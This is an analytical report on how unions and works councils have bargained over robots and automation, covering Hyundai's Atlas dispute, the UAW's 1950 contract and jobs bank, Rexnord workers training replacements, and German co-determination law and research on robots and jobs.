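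Suppose a worker earns 4 million won a month for 160 ordinary hours, or 25,000 won an hour. Twenty hours of overtime at one and a half times that rate add 750,000 won, for a total of 4.75 million. If robots cut the overtime to five hours, the worker loses 562,500 won a month, or about 12% of total pay, even though Hyundai has not dismissed anyone or lowered the hourly rate. Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026) reported that the union feared a loss of this kind even if the robots did not immediately replace anyone.

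With a fixed salary of 4.75 million won, the worker would lose nothing. Hyundai would still pay for 15 hours of overtime that nobody worked, so the robot would save it less. A fixed salary could also make workers more willing to accept robots, as salaries may have made cutters at one football maker in Sialkot more willing to use the new die.

Demand for cars varies, and overtime lets a company pay for extra hours only when it needs them. Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive technology at Daelim University, said that Hyundai would lose much of that flexibility if it accepted the union's demand. Lee Ho-geun of Daeduk University worried that workers would be less motivated if their pay no longer depended on performance. Yoo Il-ho of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry expected workers at smaller manufacturers to make the same demand, although those firms would find it harder to pay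 for idle hours.

In July, Hyundai and the union agreed that a joint task force would study the fixed-pay proposal, which would protect only workers who keep their jobs. A Hyundai official stressed that agreeing to study it did not mean adopting it, and the reported terms of the August deal do not include it.

### Were the strikes about robots?

Newspapers in several countries presented the dispute as the car industry's first strike over humanoid robots, but Hyundai rejected this description. In a statement reported in Ars Technica's *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026), the company said the union's demands focused on wages, bonuses and the retirement age. It also said that the possible use of robots in Korea was not part of the talks, and that it would discuss any expansion beyond Georgia with workers' representatives.

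Hyundai's statement is hard to reconcile with the union's demands, which included job guarantees related to AI. The August deal also covered robotics, and *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) lists new technology among the main issues that had delayed the deal. Fixed monthly pay is a compensation issue, but the union wanted it partly because of robots.

Still, money was probably the main cause. The union asked for a base-pay rise of 149,600 won a month and a performance bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, which would have cost about 3.1 trillion won. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reported that large bonuses at the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had left Hyundai workers feeling worse off by comparison. The union had also held partial strikes in 2025, before Hyundai announced when Atlas would start work. *현대차 노사,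 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers among the issues that had divided the two sides, but does not list robots.

The negotiations also suggest that keeping Atlas out was not the workers' main aim. Before the strikes, Hyundai had offered 89,000 won a month in base pay, a bonus of 350% and a lump sum of 10 million won. By the end of August, it had raised all three. On robots, the union settled for information and cooperation, and most of those who voted accepted that.

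The robots may still have made members more willing to strike. A worker who expects fewer hours or an early end to the job has more reason to want money now and less reason to protect the company's future profits. The strike ballot had no separate question about robots, so its results can't show how many members thought this way.

### Hyundai's case for the robots

Hyundai argues that it needs robots to remain competitive. Its sales rose 3.4% in the first quarter of 2026, but its operating profit fell 30.8%, largely because of American tariffs. Chinese carmakers are also expanding quickly, especially in electric cars. If they use robots to build cars more cheaply and Hyundai does not, Hyundai could lose sales, and Korean workers could lose jobs even if the union keeps the robots out. Executives also say that Atlas will take on heavy, repetitive and dangerous work.

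Huxiu cites a Korean research institute's estimate that an Atlas costs about $130,000 and could save that much in labour in around two years under ideal conditions. Hyundai workers earn about $80,000 a year on average, so a robot that replaced one of them would recover its price in just under 20 months, not counting power and repairs. If it replaced three workers, as in the union's calculation, it would take about seven months. But Atlas has not yet been shown to do one person's job for a whole shift, let alone three people's jobs around the clock.

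Hyundai also wants to sell Atlas to other companies. 최 pointed out in October that the group first has to prove in its own factories that the robot saves money. The group's share price rose to record highs after the January announcement, and the union remarked that investors now valued Hyundai as a robotics company. Hyundai would therefore have reason to showcase the robots in its factories even if they did little at first to make its cars cheaper. This is a reasonable commercial aim, but it weakens the claim that Hyundai needs humanoids to survive as a carmaker.

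### Who teaches Atlas its job

Atlas trains at the Robotics Metaplant Application Center, on the site of the Georgia factory. The centre began pilot operations in June 2026, the month of the union's strike vote, and opened fully in September. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches laid out as in a factory. The robots repeatedly pick up and carry parts, including wheels and tyres, while researchers watch their movements on monitors.

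After each attempt, engineers use the record of successes and failures to improve the robot's AI model, then have the robot try again. They may also start from human demonstrations. In 2025 Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute described training a policy for Atlas on teleoperated demonstrations. For whole-body movement, engineers have recorded people with motion-capture equipment and let the robot practise in simulation. Edaily reported that Atlas learned football moves this way, though sorting car parts requires other skills.

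설 (2026), in *공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*, reported that Atlas is learning about its working environment partly from data collected at Hyundai's innovation centre in Singapore. Engineers use the data to test how the robot recognises parts, plans its movements from camera images and adapts to changes.

Neither company has said that it uses recordings of Korean workers, and published accounts of the training do not mention any. The companies have not released a full list of their data, so they could still be using them. But Hyundai has little need for such recordings yet, because hired operators can demonstrate moving and sorting parts without years of experience in the job, as at the Leju centre in Beijing. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reported that Hyundai plans to build a centre about ten times as large in Georgia in 2027, which would give it room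 to record many more attempts.

The union does not appear to have bargained over training data. Neither its reported demands nor the reported terms of the deal cover who may record workers, what Hyundai may do with the recordings or what it should pay for them. The union's bargaining power came from its ability to stop car production in Korea, but its strikes did not stop Atlas from training in Georgia.

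Data could become more important when Hyundai tries to move Atlas to assembly in 2030. Fitting a flexible cable or a door seal depends on touch, and the company may want demonstrations from people who do it every day. The union would be in a much stronger position than the tailors near Delhi, because it represents most of the people in Korea who could supply the recordings. The union could use the August promise of transparency to ask now whether Hyundai plans to make such recordings. But Hyundai also employs assembly workers in Georgia, and could try to record them if the Korean union refused.

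## American factory unions: shared gains, income guarantees and training replacements

The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents workers at General Motors, Ford and Stellantis (formerly Chrysler), was bargaining over new machinery long before the Hyundai dispute. In 1950 it accepted new technology in return for yearly raises, and in 1984 it won pay for members whose jobs disappeared. In 2026 it asked for a share of the gains from AI and robots. Steelworkers at a bearing factory in Indianapolis had less bargaining power because their employer had already decided to close the factory when it asked them to train their replacements.

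### Four cents an hour for accepting machines

On 23 May 1950, GM and the UAW agreed on a five-year contract that directly covered 275,000 workers (Jason, 1950, *UAW's Contract Victory at GM Marks a Turning Point*). It tied wages to the cost of living and added a yearly raise, the annual improvement factor, which TIME's *Wages & Salaries* put at 4 cents an hour. The clause, which union president Walter Reuther quoted in *Report to the Membership* (1951), states that living standards depend on technological progress and "a cooperative attitude on the part of all parties".

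Reuther valued 120 hours of holiday pay at about $220, which implies an average wage of $1.83 an hour. The annual four-cent raise was therefore about 2.2% on top of inflation. He expected the new contracts to be worth 35 cents an hour in wages and benefits by their last year, or $700 a year for a full-time worker. GM had fixed the raise in advance, so it could not reduce the raise when workers produced more. The Chicago machinists expected their employer to cut piece rates in that situation.

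GM's president, Charles Wilson, was pleased that the UAW had rejected "the erroneous idea that machines take the bread out of the workmen's mouths". In a socialist critique, *GM Contract and Unemployment*, Coben (1950) replied that the union had never opposed machines. Coben thought Wilson's real target was a shorter working week, which Wilson had listed among the things that could waste the benefits of technology. Shorter hours would let a factory keep everyone employed as machines took over some of the work, but the union could not demand them from GM for five years.

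Coben had found a gap in the contract, because only people who still had jobs would get the raise. Suppose new machines increased output per hour by 4% in a year. After paying the 2.2% raise, GM would spend about 1.7% less on labour for each car. If it sold no more cars, it would also need about 10,600 fewer of its 275,000 workers. Growing sales could keep those people employed, but the contract did not guarantee their jobs.

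The five-year term proved less rigid than Coben feared. In May 1953 GM reopened the contract, increased the improvement factor to 5 cents and raised pensions from $125 to $137.50 a month. MotorCities notes that reopening contracts later helped the companies too. In 1979 Chrysler reopened its own contract to cancel promised raises, as the government required in return for loan guarantees.

Fortune magazine named the 1950 agreement the Treaty of Detroit. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018) argues that the union gave up its attempt to gain more control over production in exchange for good pay and benefits. The union could still bargain for a share of the savings from new machines, but it had largely stopped trying to influence which machines GM bought or where GM built factories.

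### The Jobs Bank, 1984 to 2009

By 1984 the union feared that robots would replace its members on the assembly line. Assembly Magazine's *Breaking the Bank* describes the deal the union made with the three big carmakers, which let them bring in automation if they kept paying the workers they no longer needed. These workers went into a "jobs bank", where they could study, do community service or, in some cases, sit in the factory until the company found them another job.

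The jobs bank covered workers whose jobs GM cut for any reason except falling car sales, according to Milne-Tyte (2009) in *GM ends its jobs bank program*. Milne-Tyte put the pay at about 90% of a worker's salary, while Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009) put it at nearly 100%. According to *GM, UAW cut deal on jobs bank*, workers had to accept a new job only if it was in their line of work and within 50 miles of the old one.

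These terms changed the return on a robot. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of someone who earns $50,000 a year would normally pay for itself in two years, ignoring power and repairs. But if the worker goes into the bank on full pay, the robot saves no wages until that person retires or fills a vacancy elsewhere. A carmaker therefore had a reason to automate jobs that were about to become vacant and to retrain the people it displaced. Workers in such a scheme would have little to lose by demonstrating their jobs, provided they expected the payments to last.

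The bargain depended on the companies having other jobs to offer, but they shrank. The jobs bank held 25,000 workers from the three companies at its peak in the early 1990s, according to *Autoworkers adjust to life without jobs* (2010). Later press reports cited by Assembly Magazine put GM's share at 5,000 to 6,000 people and its cost at up to $800 million a year. At $800 million, the cost is at least $133,000 per person, so the estimate either includes health care and other benefits or is too high. *Big 3 seek to shut jobs bank* gives lower figures from the contracts. GM had agreed to contribute up to $2.1 billion over four years, or $525 million a year, while Ford had agreed to $944 million and Chrysler to $451 million.

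Critics of the jobs bank saw people collecting wages for no work while the companies lost money. Dana Johnson, chief economist at the bank Comerica, said the carmakers were following rules that no longer suited a global economy. Dean Braid, who had worked for GM for 28 years and was in the jobs bank in Flint, Michigan, thought it should continue until the carmakers invested more in America and stopped moving production to cheaper countries. The Detroit Bureau called the jobs bank one of the industry's most progressive programmes because it kept companies from treating workers as an expendable cost.

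In December 2008 the US government made closing the jobs bank a condition of $17.4 billion in rescue loans for GM and Chrysler. GM had already bought out most of the workers in it. On 2 February 2009 it moved the remaining 1,600 to state unemployment benefits and a company supplement, which together paid about 72% of their normal wages. At an assumed wage of $28 an hour, the workers lost roughly $26 million a year in pay. GM would have saved more than that, since the state now paid part of their benefits, but the savings were still small next to the loans, and by then the bank mattered mainly as a symbol.

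The guarantee lasted 25 years. A worker who was 35 when the union accepted the bargain was about 60 when it ended, so it may have protected many of the original members for most of their careers. Younger workers got much less from it.

### A share of the gains from robots

At the union's convention in Detroit on 16 June 2026, UAW president Shawn Fain called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat". He said that productivity had soared while wages had not kept up, and that workers who create more value should receive more of it. He made no specific demands, according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*, and the next talks with the three carmakers are not due until 2028.

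Like Hyundai, the carmakers reply that they need automation to compete with Chinese manufacturers. They also say that productive factories attract investment. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* points to GM's Factory ZERO in Detroit, where about 50 robots work alongside people. GM recently laid off more than 1,000 workers involved in making electric vehicles. If the robots had caused all those layoffs, each would have replaced more than 20 people, which is hard to believe when the robots still need people to work with them. Weak demand for electric cars is a more likely cause.

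The meaning of a "share" is still undecided. A yearly raise like the one in 1950 would reward the workers who stay, while a new jobs bank would support those who leave. The union could also return to Coben's proposal, and in 2023 it asked unsuccessfully for a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Suppose robots cut the work at a factory of 1,000 people by a fifth. The company could dismiss 200 of them or put everyone on 32 hours. Paying everyone for 40 hours would save no wages. Paying for 36 would cut the wage bill by 10%, and each worker would lose 10% of their pay but gain a day off a week. Both sides might accept something like this, but a competitor that dismissed 200 people would have lower costs.

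The current GM contract, published by UAW (2023), mainly requires notice and discussion of new technology. GM must tell the local union in writing about planned technology, as far in advance as practicable, and describe the equipment, its use and the likely installation date. A joint committee at the plant discusses the effects and the training workers will need. If that committee cannot settle a dispute, a national committee can consider it, and disputes that remain unresolved can go into the grievance procedure.

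The contract also says that new technology alone does not justify moving work from union members to other employees. This could help the union in a dispute like the one at Ford in the late 1960s over who would write the machine-tool tapes. But if engineers are the first to do a new kind of work, they normally keep it. This part of the contract also doesn't let the union stop GM from giving the work to a robot.

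Delegates at the 2026 convention raised strike pay to $550 a week and set aside $100 million for organising and bargaining (UAW, 2026). The union's account of that day does not mention AI or robots. Fain's slate won the union's elections that autumn. Rinberg (2026) disputes Fain's claim that the union has moved from defence to offence, arguing in *The UAW Needs a Strategy for the Future of Manufacturing* that it has only just started to defend itself. Rinberg also argues that a long habit of cooperating with management left the union unable to protect members when carmakers cut back on electric vehicles. The money and a strike threat may help in 2028, but the union first has to decide what to ask for.

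### What American employers have to bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires a unionised employer to bargain over pay, hours and other working conditions, but not to reach an agreement. If the two sides reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer. Fewer than one in ten American factory workers belong to a union, so most employers have no duty to bargain.

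The Supreme Court has never settled whether companies must bargain with unions over the decision to automate. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a company had replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who did the same jobs in the same plant. The court ruled that the company should have bargained first, because the business had not changed and labour costs were something a union could discuss. But in a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the ruling should not extend to decisions to invest in labour-saving machinery, which he placed "at the core of entrepreneurial control".

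In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The court said that an employer has to bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business, and that this company did not have to. It expressly left automation for later cases. An employer that buys robots to do its workers' jobs can cite Stewart's opinion in *Fibreboard*, while a union can argue that replacing a person with a machine at the same station to save wages resembles the contracting out in that case. The employer probably has the better argument, because buying robots, unlike hiring a contractor, usually takes a large investment.

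The law is clearer about a decision's effects on workers. Even when an employer can make the decision alone, *First National Maintenance* requires it to bargain over those effects, early enough for the talks to matter. The union can ask for severance pay, transfers, retraining or a say in the order of layoffs.

A union may have a stronger right to bargain over recording its members than over the robot they help to train. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, ruled that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace, partly because the footage could get workers fired. A camera on a tailor's head is visible, but it changes how the tailor works and can also lead to discipline, so an employer would probably have to bargain before introducing one. The leading rulings do not, however, cover recording workers to train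 robots.

An employer may reply that the union gave up this right in its contract. Endurance Environmental Solutions, a waste company, had a contract that let it "implement changes in equipment", and it relied on those words when it decided to put cameras in its trucks, according to National Law Review. In December 2024 the board used this case to restore a stricter test, described in NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*. A union now loses its right to bargain over a change only if it has clearly and unmistakably given up that right. Under the previous test, from 2019, the change only had to fall within the scope of the contract's wording.

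The stricter test may not last. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that it conflicts with several appeals courts' approach. After President Trump fired a board member, the board lacked enough members to decide cases for 345 days, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. It regained a quorum in January 2026, and the Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would start rethinking union-friendly precedents from the Biden years. The first one it reversed, in September, concerned workers' outbursts. The *Endurance* ruling is an obvious candidate for reversal, so a union worried about cameras would be safer with a contract clause that names them.

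### An extra $4 an hour to train a replacement

In October 2016, Rexnord, a Milwaukee manufacturer, announced that it would close its bearing factory in Indianapolis and move the work to Monterrey, Mexico, and McAllen, Texas. About 350 people worked at the factory. Its products were known for their quality, and the company was profitable.

The Intercept's *Factory Near Carrier Sends Jobs to Mexico but Trump Just Tweets* (2016) cites local reports that Rexnord expected to save $15 million a year, or about $43,000 for each of the 350 workers. A typical worker earned $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year, so the United Steelworkers local would have had to offer pay cuts of around 80% to match the saving. It bargained over severance instead.

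Under the severance agreement Rexnord and the local union reached in December, workers would get $1,500, a week's pay for each year of service and six months of health insurance, according to WFYI's *Rexnord And Local Union Reach Severance Agreement* (2016). They would get the pay based on years of service only if they stayed until the end. HuffPost reported that the agreement also required everyone to cooperate with the closure, including by "allowing themselves to be viewed while working" and answering questions about their work.

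The Intercept reported that Rexnord's severance package required workers to train their replacements. Rexnord told HuffPost that hands-on training was voluntary and separate from the agreement. A union official said the company began offering volunteers extra pay only after workers complained to the media, so both accounts may be right about different stages. The extra pay was $4 an hour, and about 20 people accepted.

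The extra pay was worth much more to some workers than to others, relative to their severance. A worker who trained replacements full-time for four months would earn about $2,800 extra. Brian Reed, an assembler with 24 years' service, would get about $25,500 in severance, while Arromoneo Baskin, 32, who had worked there for four years, would get about $5,500. Baskin volunteered, and also agreed to spend a few months training workers in Monterrey. Reed refused, and told colleagues who accepted that they were as greedy as the company. But length of service does not explain every choice, since Mark Elliott, 52, also volunteered after more than two decades there.

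Another machinist compared the training to crossing a picket line. Baskin said that anyone who objected could pay his bills. The journalist Farah Stockman followed three of the workers for several years and writes in *What happens to workers when factory shuts down?* (2021) that their differences kept them from speaking "with one voice". John Feltner, the white vice president of the factory's union, strongly opposed the training. Stockman said in an interview carried by WMKY, a public radio station, that many Black workers thought it was racist to refuse to train Mexicans.

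Because the closure was settled and 20 workers had volunteered, one more refusal was unlikely to save anyone's job. Like a tailor bargaining alone over a head camera, a worker could expect little more than payment for the trouble and, in this case, for the anger of colleagues. To receive severance, even workers who refused the $4 had to let the trainees watch them, so Rexnord already had much of the cooperation it needed. Workers would probably have had more bargaining power before the decision, when their help could still have affected the cost of moving.

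The Associated Press (2017) reported that by late September 2017 only 11 union members remained, finishing up. Feltner took a lower-paid maintenance job at a hospital. Wally Hall had planned to open a restaurant. He had no health insurance when he felt chest pains, did not go to hospital, and died of a heart attack. Shannon Mulcahy, who ran the furnaces, was miserable without work, even after a wealthy lawyer read about her and paid off her mortgage.

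### How a trainee differs from a robot

Mulcahy had agonised over whether to train her replacement, but grew close to him once she did and told him it was his turn to be "blessed" with the job. She could see that another worker would earn a living from what she taught him. A worker who demonstrates a job to a robot has no such person to help, so an employer may have to rely more on money to persuade them. There would also be no foreign trainee to divide the workers, which might make it easier for them to refuse together to do the training.

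A human trainee can ask Mulcahy why she adjusts a furnace at a particular moment, so the trainee can learn much more from watching her than a robot could from a video of her. A worker could hide a trick from either by leaving it out, but a person might notice that something was missing and work out what it was.

Rexnord also had to train a new workforce in Monterrey and then keep it. It needed volunteers such as Baskin to travel to Mexico for months, and if a worker there left for a better job, someone had to teach a replacement. By contrast, a company can copy a trained robot's control program to a similar robot in another factory without further help from the original worker.

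## Works councils and robots in Germany

A German employer that wants to film its workers usually has to reach an agreement with their works council first. All employees of a workplace elect the council, whether or not they belong to a union, and the Works Constitution Act gives it its powers. Any workplace with at least five permanent employees can have a council, but the workers have to initiate the election themselves. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) cites figures showing that 41% of German workers had a works council in 2015. The share was 89% in workplaces with more than 500 employees and 9% in those with 5 to 50, so a car factory will almost certainly have a council and a small sewing workshop probably won't.

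### Recordings need agreement, robots mostly do not

The works council's power depends on what the employer is planning. The table follows the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation of the Act.

| The employer's plan | The council's right | If the two sides disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduce devices that can monitor workers (section 87) | Agreement | A conciliation committee decides |
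| Introduce new machinery or AI (section 90) | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
| Change jobs so much that workers need new skills (section 97) | Agreement on retraining | A conciliation committee decides |
| Reorganise a workplace at substantial cost to staff (sections 111 and 112) | Consultation on the change, agreement on compensation | The employer decides on the change, and a committee can set the compensation |
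| Dismiss a worker (section 102) | Consultation | The employer can dismiss, but the worker may keep the job during a lawsuit |

Section 87 covers devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the Federal Labour Court has long held that a device only has to be suitable for monitoring. An employer would therefore probably fail if it argued that a head camera is exempt because it is designed to train a robot. Cameras whose serial numbers are matched to factory IDs, like those at Pearl Global, are clearly suitable for monitoring, as is a teleoperation system that logs who made each movement and how long it took.

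The court has also applied the rule to headsets that the employer could not assign to individual workers, according to SHRM's *Germany headset system monitoring subject to co-determination*. But it ruled that the employer had to negotiate with the central works council, which represents the whole company, instead of the local one, because the system affected more than one site. This could help workers asked to train robots, since a company could not simply move its cameras from a factory where workers object to another in Germany where they are more willing.

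The council's right to agree lets it delay the recordings, but it may not be able to block them. If talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation committee, with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair who votes only to break a tie. The committee has to weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees, and its decision replaces an agreement. It could allow the recordings on conditions the council dislikes. But the employer cannot lawfully start recording until the committee has decided, and it pays for the committee. In the United States, an employer could usually go ahead after a deadlock.

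A works agreement could ban the use of footage to measure performance, limit who can see it and forbid its sale. Holger Schott, a works council member at the vehicle-parts maker ZF Wabco, told IG Metall Baden-Württemberg, the regional branch of the metalworkers' union, that workers' greatest fear about a "robot colleague" was that it would monitor them. He advised ruling this out from the start. Workers can waive their rights under a works agreement only with the council's consent. Either side can normally cancel the agreement with three months' notice, but on matters that a conciliation committee can decide, the old terms apply until new ones replace them. The machinists at Lynn had no such protection when General Electric ended their programme.

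The council has less influence over the robot itself. The employer must inform the council about planned machinery and AI early enough to consider its objections, but can then go ahead. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but since 2021 the Act has exempted it from this requirement when it has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details. An expert might notice that a contract allows the camera supplier to resell the footage, which a council of assembly workers could easily miss.

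If the change threatens serious losses for a large part of the workforce, the council can also demand a compensation plan. The worker in the earlier example faced an added 20% risk of losing $40,000. A plan that paid $30,000 to anyone who lost their job would cut that worker's expected loss from $8,000 to $2,000. The committee can't impose a plan so expensive that it endangers the company or the remaining jobs, and it can't impose one at all on a company in its first four years.

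Works councils also cannot call a strike, which only a union can do, or set pay that a union normally negotiates. A council might therefore have trouble demanding a fee for each hour of footage. In practice, though, it can use its powers on one subject to bargain over another. Findeisen and colleagues note that employers have reason to cooperate on matters outside the council's formal powers because the council can make trouble on matters within them. An employer in a hurry to start recording might offer a job guarantee that no committee could have forced on it.

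The employer may be able to avoid needing the works council's consent to record workers by hiring demonstrators elsewhere, as Chinese training centres do. The council at the factory that gets the robot would then have a right to consultation and perhaps compensation, but it could not block the recordings used to train the robot.

### Why a signature is not enough

An employer cannot easily get around the works council by asking workers for individual consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if people give it freely. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, considers this unlikely in most workplaces because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. German law recognises some exceptions, for instance when workers benefit from agreeing. A worker who earns a bonus for an afternoon of teleoperation,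 and could have refused without penalty, might give valid consent. Veena Devi could not have given valid consent, because her supervisor near Delhi told her to put the camera back on.

Workers who consent to being filmed can withdraw that consent at any time. The company would then normally have to stop using their personal data, but withdrawal does not make its earlier use unlawful, and a robot already trained on the footage may keep working. Employers therefore tend to rely on other legal grounds, such as a legitimate business interest or a works agreement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that works agreements must still meet the general requirements of the GDPR, so a works council cannot approve a use of the footage that would otherwise be unlawful.

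The EU's AI Act is due to add further protection from 2 December 2027. An amendment postponed this from August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The Act classes several workplace uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or evaluate their performance, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. Employers using such systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs, and tell workers and their representatives before putting the systems into use.

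Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) points out that national consultation laws still apply. It also cites the duty to inform workers in Article 26(7) of the AI Act as if it were already binding, but that article is in Chapter III, Section 3, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists as postponed.

The delay matters fairly little for German workers with a works council, because section 87 already gives the council more than a right to information, but it matters more in workplaces without one. Once the duties start, they will probably cover only some uses of a head camera. Software that used the camera's footage to rank tailors by idle time would be high-risk, but collecting the footage only to train a robot probably would not be.

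### Teaching Apollo at Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz began exploring uses for Apollo, a humanoid robot from the Texas company Apptronik, in March 2024. Apollo is about 1.73 metres tall and can lift 25 kilograms. According to Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024), Mercedes wanted it to bring parts to the production line and inspect them. Reuters' *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* (2025) reported a year later that Mercedes had invested a "low double-digit million-euro sum" in Apptronik. Mercedes was testing fewer than ten of the robots in Berlin and in Kecskemét, Hungary, according to All About Industries' *Mercedes invests in humanoid robots*.

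Mercedes-Benz says that employees with "real-life production know-how" taught the robots through teleoperation and augmented reality, which adds computer images to what the wearer sees. Mercedes presented its employees' part in the training as a strength of the project, whereas Hyundai has not said that it uses recordings of its Korean workers. The next step was for the robots to work autonomously at Mercedes's Digital Factory Campus in Berlin-Marienfelde. Their progress since March 2025 is unclear.

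The terms are also unclear, including whether the employees volunteered, whether they were paid extra, and whether they can object to Apptronik using the recordings for other customers. That last point matters because Mercedes owns part of Apptronik, which wants to sell the same robot to Mercedes's competitors. In Berlin, section 87 would very probably have required an agreement with the works council, since teleoperation records how each person works, but it is not known what the council asked for or got. The Act does not apply to the factory in Hungary.

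The demonstrators probably had less to fear for their own jobs than the tailors near Delhi. In March 2025 Mercedes and its central works council agreed on a package of cost cuts that also ruled out compulsory redundancies in Germany until the end of 2034. The deal resembles the no-layoff clause at NUMMI, although it covered costs in general and was not a payment for training robots. WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* describes the robots as part of the company's cost-cutting as well. If Mercedes can't dismiss people, Apollo can save wages mainly by doing the work of those who retire or accept money to leave.

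### Where the missing jobs were, 1994 to 2014

Germany's experience with earlier robots followed that pattern. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) combined the social security records of nearly all private-sector employees with counts of the robots installed in 25 industries. The robots were mostly programmable arms for tasks such as welding and painting. Carmakers added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014.

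The robot counts covered industries, not places, so the economists had to estimate how many robots each of 402 counties got. For a county r, they calculated:

predicted robots per worker = Σ (empⱼᵣ / empᵣ) × (Δrobotsⱼ / empⱼ)

Here empⱼᵣ is the number of people in the county who worked in industry j in 1994, and empᵣ is the county's total employment. Δrobotsⱼ is the number of robots the industry added nationally, and empⱼ is its national workforce in 1994. The sum runs over all 25 industries. If 10% of a county's workers made cars and the car industry added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, cars would contribute 10 robots per 1,000 workers to the county's total.

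Dauth and colleagues compared job growth in counties with high and low predicted numbers of robots. A boom in German car sales could have led firms both to buy robots and to hire people, which would hide any job losses the robots caused. To avoid this problem, they used only the variation they could predict from robot purchases in the same industries in seven other European countries. They also accounted for trade with China and eastern Europe and for spending on computers.

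Each robot was associated with a loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about two jobs in other sectors, so total employment hardly changed. (An earlier version of the study, *German Robots*, put the loss at two.) Most of the new jobs were in services for other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security. Some of them may not have been new. If a carmaker dismissed its cleaners and hired a cleaning company, the cleaning jobs would move from manufacturing to services in the statistics, even though the work was the same.

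These estimates are also imprecise. By the more cautious of the paper's two measures of error, the result for manufacturing is consistent with anything from nearly four jobs lost per robot to a small gain. The estimated gain in services is just as uncertain. The study provides stronger evidence that robots did not cause a large fall in total employment than that the manufacturing losses and service gains cancelled out exactly.

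The records track individuals, so Dauth and colleagues could also see who was not working in the factories in 2014. The table shows the effect of one extra robot per 1,000 workers in a county.

| People in manufacturing in 2014 | Change per 1,000 manufacturing jobs in 1994 |
| --- | --- |
| Still at the factory where they worked in 1994 | +1.7 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, but at another factory | −2.5 |
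| Started their working lives after 1994 | −2.5 |
| Worked in another sector in 1994 | −0.5 |
| Worked in another region in 1994 | 0.0 |
| Had no job in 1994 | −0.9 |
| Total | −4.7 |

People who already worked in manufacturing account for only 0.8 of the 4.7 missing jobs. Robots made them more likely to stay at their old factory, but those who left had more trouble finding another manufacturing job. More than half of the missing jobs would have gone to people who started their careers after 1994. Many of them seem to have gone into services instead.

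Dauth and colleagues suggest that factories kept their existing workers because dismissing people in Germany is expensive and because factories that became more productive needed people for other tasks. About three-quarters of the extra workers who stayed were in a different occupation by 2014, usually one that paid better and involved less routine work. Average earnings barely changed, but workers who stayed gained, while those who had to leave their factory often lost a lot. Young people in the affected counties were more likely to go to university and less likely to do an apprenticeship, so some may have ended up better off.

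This effect kept about twice as large a share of existing workers at their old factory in counties with strong unions as in those with weak ones. In the strong-union counties, the total loss of manufacturing jobs was also about a third as large, and the shortfall of young workers was smaller. This counts against the idea that unions protected older members at the expense of newcomers. But counties with strong unions may differ in other ways, and the two estimates of total job losses are too imprecise to show that the losses differed.

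These results suggest that a worker who demonstrates a job to a robot may have less to lose than the worker's children. A works council can bargain for the employees who elect it, but teenagers who will never get an apprenticeship at the factory can't vote in its elections.

### Do employee representatives keep robots out?

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives used more advanced technology. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), covered 28 countries and found the same for robots specifically. These findings point against the idea that employers might buy fewer robots if councils make them more expensive by protecting jobs.

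The finding is a correlation, as the three economists acknowledge. They compared workplaces at one point in time, so they could not tell whether the representatives or the robots came first. Workers may elect representatives because they hear that robots are coming. Well-run companies may also be more likely to tolerate representation and to invest. The finding makes it unlikely that representatives block robots everywhere, but it does not show that electing them would lead a company to buy more robots.

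Findeisen and colleagues came closer to establishing cause, at least for the effect on workers. They followed production workers in German workplaces that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and matched each with a similar worker in a workplace that had no robots. They compared workplaces with works councils only with others that had them. In workplaces with councils, workers were about four percentage points more likely than their matches to stay after the robots arrived. Robots had no such effect in workplaces without councils. Councils also seem to have prevented pay cuts for workers in routine manual jobs, whose wages were about 3.5% higher than they otherwise would have been.

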